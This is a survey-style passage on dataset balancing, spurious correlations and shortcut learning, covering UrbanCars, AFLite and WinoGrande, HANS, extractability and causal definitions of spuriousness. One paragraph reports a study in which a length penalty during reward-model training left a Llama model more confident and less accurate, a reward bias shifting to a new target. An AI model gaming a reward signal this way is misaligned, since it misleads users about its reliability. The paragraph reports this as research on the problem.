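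The experiment trained ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on the edited pairs mixed with a fresh sample of ordinary SNLI examples in each pass. The model got both members right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary data was 88.4%, about a point below the original model's. However, the test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs and targeted the same kind of word pairs. The results therefore show that the edits repaired the correlations they targeted, but not whether other correlations grew stronger, as Joshi and He had found with human edits.

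### Pictures with two shortcuts

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to test how removing one shortcut affects another. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on a city or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car type in 95% of training images, and they are independent of each other given the car type.

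Li and colleagues balanced the data by reducing every combination of car and chosen attribute to the size of the smallest. They report gaps relative to accuracy on images distributed like the training data. The table shows these gaps as accuracies, which are easier to compare.

| Attribute balanced | Training distribution | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
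| None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing the background fixed the errors on mismatched backgrounds but lowered accuracy on mismatched objects from 86.4% to 56.2%. Balancing the object lowered accuracy on mismatched backgrounds even more. Unlike the word pairs in SNLI, the shortcut left unbalanced did not become more skewed in the data, because the two shortcuts are independent within each class.

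Balancing both attributes nearly closed the gaps, but mainly by making the model less accurate than the unbalanced one in every column except the last. According to the 2023 supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, the training set has 4,000 images per class, and only 0.25% of them, or ten per class, have both attributes mismatched. Full balance therefore leaves only 80 of the 8,000 training images.

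Balancing one attribute leaves 800 images, so the smaller training set might also explain some of the harm in the middle rows, but it cannot explain all of it. Li and colleagues also tried a method that keeps all 8,000 images and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. When this method used only the background labels, accuracy on mismatched objects still fell to about 69%.

They compare the effect to Whac-A-Mole because suppressing one shortcut increases a model's reliance on others. Alavi (2026) explains it somewhat differently in *Peel, Don't Whack*, treating the model as a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from the car and from each shortcut. A shortcut that matches the label with probability ρ contributes log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) in favour of the class it points to, which is about 2.9 for ρ = 0.95.

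Suppose the car itself contributes 2 to the total for the correct class. When the background is mismatched and the object matches, the total is 2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2, so the classifier is right. Removing the object's influence lowers the total to 2 − 2.9 = −0.9, and the classifier is wrong. The weight on the background has not changed, but the matching object no longer offsets it. For images with both attributes mismatched, the total improves from −3.8 to −0.9.

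Alavi proves that in this model, removing the influence of more shortcuts can never lower worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of other groups. The UrbanCars results fit this result well. In both rows where Li and colleagues balanced a single attribute, accuracy with both attributes mismatched was higher than before balancing. It was also almost the same as when only the neglected attribute was mismatched, as expected if the model had stopped using the balanced attribute.

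Alavi tested the rule on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, and removed a shortcut's influence by randomising it in the training images. Randomising the background lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on birds with a mismatched watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. Accuracy also changed in the predicted directions for CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions.

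The worst group can improve and still do badly, and a designer who does not know all the shortcuts can't tell which groups will lose accuracy. In an experiment using cat and dog images with eight artificial shortcuts, Alavi randomised four, and accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were mismatched.

A related effect occurs when companies train chatbots to score well with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty when training a three-billion-parameter Llama model this way. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the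 changes.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave less room for caveats and reasoning. In either case, someone who checked only answer length would have concluded that the penalty worked. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases of this kind. For none of them was there enough reported evidence to show that the method had removed a bias instead of moving it. The experiment is only an analogue of balancing, because the penalty acts on the reward and not on a dataset.

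### Filtered data that improved generalisation

The main evidence in favour of balancing comes from Wu and colleagues (2022), whose filtered inference data made BERT more accurate on SNLI-hard and HANS. Unlike the 2023 reweighting experiment, their method added new sentences and filtered for several kinds of feature besides single words. Both differences should help, the first by providing variety.

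To check for side effects, they also used seven tests, each aimed at a different weakness of inference models. With data based on MultiNLI, average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.4%, and accuracy did not fall on any test. Reducing many correlations together therefore avoided the Whac-A-Mole pattern, in which reducing one bias strengthens another, at least among the weaknesses these tests covered.

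It is less clear how much of the gain comes from balance. One version of the data kept all of the original SNLI, including its skewed words, and added only filtered new examples. Training on this version raised accuracy on SNLI-hard from 80.3% to 81.8%, more than half of the full improvement, and did not lower accuracy on the ordinary test set. Filtering the original data as well made a larger difference on HANS, where accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 62.6% without that step.

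Wu and colleagues kept only the new examples whose labels had a high probability under a RoBERTa-large model trained on the original data. BERT therefore benefited from the predictions of a stronger model as well as from more data.

Changing the training objective worked about as well as changing the data. Product of experts trains the main model together with a deliberately biased one, so that the main model learns mostly from the examples the biased model gets wrong. Here the biased model was a hypothesis-only model. BERT trained this way on the original SNLI scored 82.9% on SNLI-hard, about the same as with the filtered data, and 90.3% on the full test set, about two points higher than with the filtered data. Combining product of experts with the filtered data raised accuracy on SNLI-hard to 84.5%.

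These gains are compatible with the bias that Serrano and colleagues found after reweighting, because a model can improve on hard examples and still do better on easy ones. Before filtering, BERT's accuracy was 10.1 points lower on SNLI-hard than on the full test set. After filtering, the gap was 5.3 points.

A more recent experiment also supports broad coverage. Alavi trained inference models on MultiNLI with 12 kinds of automatic rewriting that should not change the label. Using all 12 raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%, and no method of selecting among them did better. This experiment and the others from 2025 and 2026 used models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the size of the effects in the leading models is uncertain.

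Some recent work changes the training process rather than the data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces a method that looks for an incidental property of the fine-tuning data without labels for it, then removes the corresponding part of each training update. On three datasets, the method achieved a better tradeoff between reducing bias and preserving performance than earlier ones.

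Bias can also come from outside the fine-tuning data. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) concludes that a model fine-tuned on debiased data can remain partly biased, and that changes to the data must account for what the model has already learned.

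## Features that pretrained models have already learned

Balancing covers only the features that someone chose to count, but a pretrained model starts from different features. Language models such as BERT first learn to predict missing words in a large body of text, and in the process learn to turn any sentence into a representation, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Fine-tuning starts from these numbers, so a property that depends on a combination of words may already be a single feature for the model.

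A feature that a pretrained model has already learned can stay correlated with the label even when every word is balanced. Every word is balanced in Schwartz and Stanovsky's four phrases, "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good". Suppose a pretrained model's representation has a coordinate v that equals +1 for phrases of approval and −1 for phrases of disapproval. With labels of +1 and −1 and a weight of ¼ per phrase, the balancing sum for "good" is ¼ × (1 − 1) = 0. For v it is ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1, its maximum. Reweighting the phrases cannot lower this sum, because v equals the label for every phrase.

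In real models, a property like approval usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many coordinates. This doesn't change the balancing equations, because weights that balance every coordinate also balance every weighted sum of coordinates. The choice of model and layer used to compute the representation does matter.

A model that already has v does not need to learn that "not" and "good" interact, so balancing words may not slow its learning. This helps if the model should use v, but pretraining can also supply features it should not use, such as the tone, topic or source of a text.

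### Filtering against a learned representation

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, balances a dataset against learned features instead of words. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a test of common sense modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions written by experts. A typical question asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large". Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

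Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in such pairs, called twins, and other workers approved about 53,000 of them. Twins share most of their words and have opposite answers, which already goes a long way towards balancing single words. AFLite then filtered the questions as follows:

1. Fine-tune the language model RoBERTa on a small part of the data, discard that part, and compute RoBERTa's representation of the remaining 47,000 questions.
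2. Train a linear classifier on the representations of 10,000 randomly chosen questions and have it predict the answers to the others. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
3. Score each question by the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 75%, and go back to step 2. Stop when fewer than 500 questions qualify.

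After more than 60 rounds, 12,282 questions remained.

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with a filter based on words, which kept only the twins whose words had similar total mutual information with the answer. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far apart RoBERTa's representations of the two answers lay along the main direction of variation. The divergence was 2.53 for the unfiltered data, 2.51 after random removal, 2.42 after the word filter and 0.12 after AFLite. AFLite's low figure is unsurprising because it filters on the same representations, but the word filter's 2.42 means that filtering by words left the learned features almost as predictive as before.

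The patterns that the word filter missed were often matches in tone. In one removed question, a monkey loves playing with some balls but ignores some blocks because he found "them" exciting (or, in the twin question, dull). The answer is the object mentioned in the same tone as the last word, so "exciting" refers to the balls and "dull" to the blocks. No single word reveals the answer, because "exciting" would refer to the blocks if the monkey had ignored the balls and loved the blocks. Sakaguchi and colleagues consider this pattern a bias of the dataset. That is debatable, because it is common sense, though an easy kind, that animals play with things that excite them.

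### What the filter guarantees

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) defines the quantity that AFLite tries to reduce. For a representation Φ, a family of classifiers M and a subset S of the data, the representation bias R(Φ, S, M) is the accuracy that classifiers from M achieve on held-out parts of S after training on the rest, with only Φ as input. An ideal filter would find the subset of at least n examples with the lowest R. There are far too many subsets to search, so AFLite removes the most predictable examples in batches and is not guaranteed to find the best subset.

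If AFLite stops because too few examples qualify for removal, fewer than one batch of the remaining examples score above the threshold. If it stops because it has reached the target size, a full batch or more may still score above the threshold. In either case, a nonlinear classifier might still predict the remaining examples' labels accurately, and so might a linear classifier that uses another model's representation or more training data.

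Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on points arranged in concentric rings, which a linear classifier cannot separate. They gave 75% of the points an extra feature that let a linear classifier identify the ring. AFLite removed many of these points, after which a linear classifier failed again and a nonlinear one still succeeded. This worked because a linear classifier could solve the task only by using the added feature. With a good pretrained representation, a linear classifier may be able to solve the task without a shortcut, and AFLite cannot distinguish examples that are easy because of a shortcut from examples that are easy because the model can do the task.

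They also filtered SNLI with three representations, applying each filter to both the training and test examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Unfiltered | Random subset | GloVe filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
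| Human annotators | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

The GloVe filter used an older network built on fixed word vectors. RoBERTa scores 16 points higher on the data this filter kept than on the data kept by the RoBERTa filter, so the difficulty of a filtered dataset depends partly on the model used to filter it. Even after the strongest filter, the hypothesis-only model scored 48.5%, well above chance if the three labels remained about equally common.

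The human error rate rose from 11.9% to 22.2%. Ambiguous and mislabeled examples are hard for any model to predict, so the filter keeps them and they make up a growing share of the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that, in the extreme case, filtering with a fully capable model would leave only examples with no usable signal.

Training on filtered data can still help. A milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI examples improved RoBERTa's accuracy on the HANS test pairs in which overlapping words wrongly suggest entailment. For three types of sentence, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. However, none of these pairs are entailments, so a model that predicted entailment less often would also score higher. On photographs, the benefit of filtering did not make up for the lost data. An image model trained on all of ImageNet correctly classified 20.6% of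 a set of difficult photographs, compared with 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of the data and 8.5% after training on a random 40%.

BERT and RoBERTa did no better than chance after training on WinoGrande's 9,248 filtered training questions. Yet RoBERTa got 74.7% of the filtered test questions right after training on 10,234 questions from the larger set, which includes the questions that the AFLite filter removed. RoBERTa must therefore have learned something from the removed questions that also works on the ones the filter kept. That could be common sense or a shortcut that the filter missed.

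### Looking for leftover shortcuts in WinoGrande

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested for missed shortcuts by making the questions unanswerable. They deleted both candidate answers from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and still asked the model to choose between "trophy" and "suitcase". They gave credit only when the model got both twin sentences right, so random guessing would score 25%.

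RoBERTa solved 40.4% of the mutilated pairs from the original Winograd challenge and 31.1% of those from WinoGrande. Given only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun, it solved 33.9% and 22.3%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande has far fewer artifacts, presumably because of AFLite. They also mention that the scores may be low because some WinoGrande sentences are unnatural, such as one about buying a "steel property". A guessing model's score on 284 pairs has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the 31.1% is only weak evidence of any shortcut in WinoGrande.

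AFLite also introduced a weakness. It scores questions individually, so it often removes one twin and keeps the other, and the words they shared then occur with only one answer. Of the 1,267 questions in the development set, 699 have no twin. RoBERTa answered 78.3% of the whole set correctly but only 71.5% of the paired questions, which implies about 84% for the unpaired ones.

In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues tested language models that had not been trained on Winograd questions. The models had to complete sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ..." with "large" or "small". The best model on WinoGrande, the largest ALBERT, completed 58.7% of sentences and 20.8% of pairs correctly. Elazar and colleagues describe this performance as random because the pair score is below the 25% expected from guessing.

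The same numbers can also be read more favourably. Twins have opposite answers, so a model that picks the same word for both gets exactly one right. If s is the share of sentences answered correctly and g is the share of pairs with both answers right, the share with both wrong is 1 − 2s + g, or 3.5% here. ALBERT gave both twins the same answer in about three quarters of the pairs. When it gave different answers, it got both right six times as often as it got both wrong, whereas a model that guessed would get both right and both wrong equally often.

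### Why filtered benchmarks did not stay hard

Schwartz and Stanovsky collected the scores of early and later models on six adversarially filtered datasets. Models improved quickly on all of them, usually within a year or two.

| Dataset | Task | First baseline | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | choose how a scene continues | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | choose how a scene continues | 47% | 93% |
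| ReCoRD | answer questions about a text | 47% | 94% |
| DROP | answer questions about a text | 47 (F1) | 88 (F1) |
| αNLI | choose an explanation | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | resolve a reference | 79% | 90% |

They describe this as an arms race, in which stronger filters lead to larger models that find subtler spurious correlations. But the scores would also have risen if the larger models had become better at the tasks themselves. Filtering also causes part of the rise, because it lowers the scores of the model used for filtering, and of similar models, more than the scores of models that make different mistakes.

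Outside evidence does not settle the question either. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", and that many of the filtered questions do not meet the criteria for Winograd schemas. The comment about little progress referred to the systems of the time. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a later score of 87.5% for GPT-4. GPT-4 saw only a few example questions, which gave it little opportunity to learn the dataset's quirks, so in this respect its lower score is better evidence of ability than UNICORN's.

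Models could still have memorised the answers, because researchers usually report results on the validation questions, whose answers are public. *WinoWhat* paraphrases these questions so that researchers can check whether a model's score depends on the original wording.

### Which feature a pretrained model adopts

A predictive feature causes harm only if the model comes to rely on it. Suppose two features, a and b, agree on every training example, with both equal to +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Suppose also that the model represents an example as a·u + b·w, where u and w are perpendicular directions. A simple classifier that compares each example with the average of each class computes a score proportional to

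(a·u + b·w) · (u + w) = a|u|² + b|w|².

On a new example with a = +1 and b = −1, the score is |u|² − |w|². The classifier's prediction therefore matches whichever feature moves the representation further, even though both features predict the training labels equally well.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes Hermann and Lampinen's finding that when two image features predict the label equally well, neural networks typically rely more on the one that a linear classifier could decode more easily from the untrained network. Some networks even relied more on a feature with a linear relationship to the label than on a more predictive feature with a nonlinear relationship.

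*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether two quantities predict which feature a language model will use. One is extractability, which measures how much data and effort a classifier needs to detect the feature from the model's representation. The other is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target feature (the one that determines the label). These counterexamples discourage the model from relying on the spurious feature.

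They first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples, even though 99.8% of the sequences with a 2 still had the positive label. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect, the network kept relying on the 2 even with a large share of counterexamples.

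They then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of target and spurious features. For example, the target feature might be agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious one an opening word such as "often". The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models learned to use it even without counterexamples.

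Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not establish a causal link, which would require changing a feature's extractability and observing the result. Their sentences also came from simple templates. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning. Pretraining can lead a model to prefer the better feature, but *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) concludes that current models need a lot of data to acquire such preferences.

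Balancing a feature does not necessarily remove it from the representation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) cites Mendelson and Belinkov, who found spurious features easier to extract from models trained on balanced data. In the paper's own experiments on artificial data, one type of spurious feature stayed easy to extract even when it was independent of the label, while another became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened. A model may therefore ignore a balanced feature but still represent it, so later training could use it.

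### Learning from a few counterexamples

Pretraining can also make balance less necessary. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines the correlation between word overlap and entailment in MultiNLI. Only 727 of the 393,000 training examples have a label other than entailment even though every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. A BERT model trained from scratch scored 49.9% on HANS, no better than guessing. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and the largest RoBERTa model scored 77.1%.

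To find out whether the counterexamples were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed examples from the training data, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. The pretrained models had thus learned from a small minority of the data, so a dataset can be far from balanced and still contain enough counterexamples to correct a shortcut.

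Pretraining did not overcome every shortcut. In QQP, nearly all question pairs with the same words are paraphrases, and only 247 training pairs are counterexamples. On PAWS, a test of such counterexamples, pretrained BERT scored 36.1%, while the version trained from scratch scored 40.6%. PAWS sentences are longer than those in HANS and differ in subtler ways. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, they quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. Models therefore need more counterexamples when the distinction is harder, which fits the findings on extractability.

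The models also needed longer training. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Someone who stopped training after about three passes would have concluded that the model relied on word overlap more than necessary.

### Predictive features that nobody has listed

A designer can write counterexamples only for correlations that someone has noticed, and many predictive features in images are hard even to name. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister and colleagues trained models to predict the recorded gender of people in photographs from the COCO and OpenImages datasets. They then covered each person with a rectangle, leaving only the background.

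Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the model still ranked them correctly 70.8% of the time for COCO and 63.0% for OpenImages, against 50% for guessing. Using other versions of the test, Meister and colleagues also found clues in the outline of the person and in randomly selected objects nearby. They conclude that attempts to remove all such clues may be futile. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had earlier found that balancing the labelled objects in COCO still left models whose outputs revealed gender.

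Networks can also recognise which dataset an image came from. In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed this task as a game called Name That Dataset. Liu and He repeated it in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with much larger and more varied datasets, which they had hoped would be less biased. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes modern networks as still excellent at the game, and transforms the images to isolate different kinds of information and find out what sets the datasets apart.

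Researchers have since used the same test on datasets for driving, licence plates and emotion recognition, on text, and on 15 public collections of brain scans, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). That paper also questions what the test measures. A network may identify where an image came from by its subject matter, but it may also use resolution or compression, which would be harmless for most purposes.

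Such traces become a problem when the source predicts the label. If most scans of sick patients come from one hospital and most scans of healthy people from another, a network can score well by recognising the hospital, even if no one knows which traces it uses. A designer who knows about the two hospitals can address this without listing the traces. If both hospitals contribute sick and healthy patients in the same proportion, a trace that reveals only the hospital carries no information about the disease. A trace that also differs between sick and healthy patients within a hospital, such as a portable scanner used for the most serious cases, would still be predictive.

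## Uninformative, non-causal and unreliable features told apart

Traces of a hospital's equipment may predict illness only because sicker patients went to that hospital, whereas "amazing" predicts praise because of what the word means. Single-feature balance treats the two correlations alike. Three properties help to tell them apart:

- A feature X is uninformative about a label Y if P(Y | X) = P(Y), so that knowing X does not change the odds of any label.
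- X is non-causal if changing it, with the rest of the input held fixed, never changes the correct label.
- X is unreliable if P(Y | X) differs between the settings where people will use the model, such as two cities or two review websites.

Three words in restaurant reviews give three different patterns.

| Word | Uninformative? | Non-causal? | Unreliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | no, if these reviewers like pizza | yes, since "the sushi was amazing" is just as positive | yes, since other reviewers may prefer sushi |
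| "amazing" | no | no, since "the pizza was greasy" is negative | only slightly, since few people use it for food they disliked |
| "not" | only if praise and criticism contain it equally often | no, since removing it usually reverses the verdict | yes, since habits of negation vary |

A non-causal feature can also be reliable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and bright nights. Neither causes the other, but the moon drives both, so one will keep predicting the other. Statisticians call such a correlation spurious, but an engineer might still find it useful.

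Machine-learning researchers rarely define spuriousness causally, as statisticians do. Only 12 of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang classified did so. Far more papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one a human would not use (18%), and some gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible data distribution, so "fails to generalise" means little unless researchers specify which settings matter.

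Schwartz and Stanovsky group definitions of spurious correlation in language research into three kinds. A correlation may count as spurious because it exists for no apparent reason, does not carry over to new contexts, or links a single word to a label, which is Gardner and colleagues' criterion. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Such an attribute does predict the label in the training data, so this definition, like the second, depends on another setting where the prediction fails.

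### A grammar with three dials

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to compare the first two properties. In a simplified version, every review names a dish ("the pizza" or "the sushi"), followed by "was" or "wasn't" and then "amazing" or "greasy". Half of the reviews are positive, and three numbers control the rest:

- α ties the dish to the verdict. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability (1 − α)/4.
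- β+ is the share of positive reviews that say "was amazing". The others say "wasn't greasy".
- β− is the share of negative reviews that say "was greasy". The others say "wasn't amazing".

The probability that a review is positive is then (1 + α)/2 if it mentions pizza, (1 − β+) / (2 − β+ − β−) if it contains "wasn't", and β+ / (1 + β+ − β−) if it contains "amazing".

| α | β+ | β− | Positive, given "pizza" | Positive, given "wasn't" | Positive, given "amazing" |
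|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, four out of five pizza reviews are positive, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the label, so the dish predicts the label without affecting it. In the last row, all eight possible sentences are equally common, and each word on its own is uninformative. But replacing "was" with "wasn't" always reverses the label, and so does replacing "amazing" with "greasy". The verb and the adjective together determine the label, as in the XOR table.

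The rows in between show how hard it is to reach the full balance in the last row. "Wasn't" is uninformative only if β+ = β−, that is, if praise and criticism use negation equally often. "Amazing" is uninformative only if β+ = 1 − β−. Both conditions hold only when β+ and β− are exactly ½, that is, when people say "wasn't greasy" as often as "was amazing". Eisenstein argues that a larger grammar adds more such conditions, so full balance must be "vanishingly rare" in natural text. A departure from balance therefore need not come from annotators' habits, as it does in Gardner and colleagues' sampling model.

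Although balance is rare in nature, a designer can produce it artificially. Giving the eight sentences equal total weight turns the first row into the last. But the last row may be undesirable, because it also erases the ordinary tendency of "amazing" to signal praise. Setting α to zero removes only the link between dish and verdict. Jointly balancing those two variables can do that, under causal conditions that a later section sets out.

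Eisenstein would concentrate on correlations like this one, where a feature is informative but the label does not depend on it. Finding them requires knowledge that is not in the counts, such as that a dish's name does not determine whether the diner enjoyed it, or that changing the actors' names in a film review should not change its sentiment. A complete causal model of language is infeasible, but a few facts like these are enough to choose which correlations to remove.

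Reliability can separate "wasn't" from "amazing". Eisenstein notes that informativeness and causation don't, even though only the adjective expresses an opinion. Starting from the values in the first row, the share of negative reviews that say "wasn't amazing" would have to rise from 30% to more than 90% for "amazing" to become a sign of criticism. The share of positive reviews that say "wasn't greasy" would only have to rise from 10% to more than 30% for "wasn't" to become a sign of praise, which seems possible among people who tend to understate things. "Pizza" predicts the opposite verdict as soon as α is negative. Only the combination of verb and adjective predicts the verdict equally well at every setting.

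### Necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He) replaces the yes/no question of whether a feature causes the label with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature with something else would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label.

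A director's name in a film review has zero probability of being necessary or sufficient for the label. In an inference task, the word "not" is often necessary for the label but cannot be sufficient. If the premise says that a sum grows over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But many sentences with "not" are true. High word overlap between premise and hypothesis is similar. Changing one of the shared words usually destroys an entailment, but sentences can share all their words without one entailing the other.

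The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and acknowledges that by this definition nearly every feature in language is somewhat spurious. Oddly, the definition can also assign zero spuriousness to a feature that reverses the label. In Eisenstein's grammar, adding "wasn't" to a positive review that lacks it always gives "wasn't amazing", which is negative. "Wasn't" therefore has a probability of sufficiency of 1 and a spuriousness of zero, even though "wasn't greasy" is positive. This problem doesn't affect the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features, which depends on the probability of necessity.

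Joshi, Pan and He tested balancing in MultiNLI on an irrelevant feature, "!!" added to the ends of hypotheses, and a necessary one, word overlap. For each feature, they made the labels equally common among examples with it and among examples without it, then trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was similar in both groups for "!!", but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments.

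They suggest that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes vocabulary, but inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge of the world. This is plausible, but the test is harsher than ordinary balancing, which would train the model on both groups.

As in the paper's artificial data, balancing made the irrelevant feature ("!!") harder to extract from the model's representation but not the necessary one (overlap). The measure of extractability fell from 47.6 to 10.2 for "!!" and stayed at about 3.5 for overlap. Deleting overlap from the representation sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment, while deleting "!!" reduced accuracy only slightly.

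A necessary feature is also hard to test for. A test writer who changes the label but keeps the overlap has to change something else, and that other change may cause the model's errors. RoBERTa got 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right, but 93.6% of the non-entailed high-overlap pairs in MultiNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so part of its difficulty may not come from overlap.

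### Defaults for missing context

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that even a perfect method for removing all such correlations would be undesirable. Writers leave out most of what readers need, so readers fill the gaps with whatever is usually true. In 2022, it was sensible to answer "Who is the president of the U.S.?" with Joe Biden, even if nobody had mentioned a date. In a conversation about 2019, the answer would have been Donald Trump, and in one about the first season of *The West Wing*, Josiah Bartlet. Readers also rely on common sense. A reader who refused to assume that people are usually happy to receive a gift would miss the point of many stories.

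Defaults can mislead, as when people name Istanbul as the capital of Turkey because the largest city is often the capital. They also go out of date, and the answer to the question about the president, for example, has been Trump again since January 2025.

Language models acquire defaults about time, according to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026). They gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and found the first year at which a present or future verb became more likely than a past one. For 13 models without instruction training, this year was on average within ten months of the end of the training data. With instruction-trained models, they also stated a different current year in the prompt. The models then named the new year 94.6% of the time when asked, but their verb tenses shifted to match it only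 1.7% of the time.

The argument from defaults is weaker against Gardner and colleagues than it first appears, because they want balanced data mainly to test understanding and do not propose to balance the text from which models learn who is president. A good test could also include the question about the president with no date, with 2019 and with *The West Wing*. Only a model that has a default and drops it when the context requires would get all three right. The conflict is really over training sets, where balancing out a true regularity may keep a model from learning something it should.

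Both sides can agree about social stereotypes. Schwartz and Stanovsky generally call balancing undesirable, but they make an explicit exception for stereotypes such as links between occupation and gender, though they still expect balancing to be incomplete there. Gardner and colleagues include racial bias in datasets of abusive language among the distortions they want to control. The exception rests on the harm to people whom a guess gets wrong. Accuracy alone cannot justify it, since a guess about a nurse's gender may be right as often as many harmless guesses.

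Models still make such guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models to fill the gap in sentences like "After the shift, the nurse said ___ was tired". When a model chose "he" or "she", it tended to follow the stereotype for the occupation.

### Richer contexts and fewer training examples

One of the three alternatives to balancing that Schwartz and Stanovsky proposed in 2022 was to add examples with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor to both pretraining and task datasets, so that models learn what reverses a word's usual meaning. In Eisenstein's grammar, this amounts to keeping β+ and β− well below 1, which is much easier than setting both to ½. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models could learn from a few hundred counterexamples about word overlap, which gives the proposal some support, at least for simple contexts.

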